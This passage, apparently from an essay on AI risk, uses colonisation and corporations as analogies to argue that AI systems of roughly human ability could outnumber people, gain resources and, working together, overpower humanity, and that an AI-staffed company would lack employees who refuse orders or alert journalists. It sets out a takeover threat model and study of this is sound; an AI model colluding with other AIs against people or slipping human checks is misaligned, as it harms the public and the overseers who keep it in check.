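Colonised peoples were as intelligent as the colonisers, so their history shows that a group can lose nearly everything to another that is no more intelligent. It also shows that trade can continue alongside seizure, since European settlers in North America bought furs from Native Americans for generations while taking their land. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that strength changes over time, so a group that respects its neighbours' property today may not do so later.

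People created corporations by law, which makes them the only stronger party in the table that the weaker one designed. Their aims still sometimes conflict with the public's. Governments can fine them, customers can leave for a competitor, and employees can refuse an order or talk to a journalist. A company staffed entirely by AI might have no employees who would do either. It could also be dangerous without being smarter than we are. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs of roughly human ability could come to outnumber us and have more resources, and could then have the advantage if they worked together against us.
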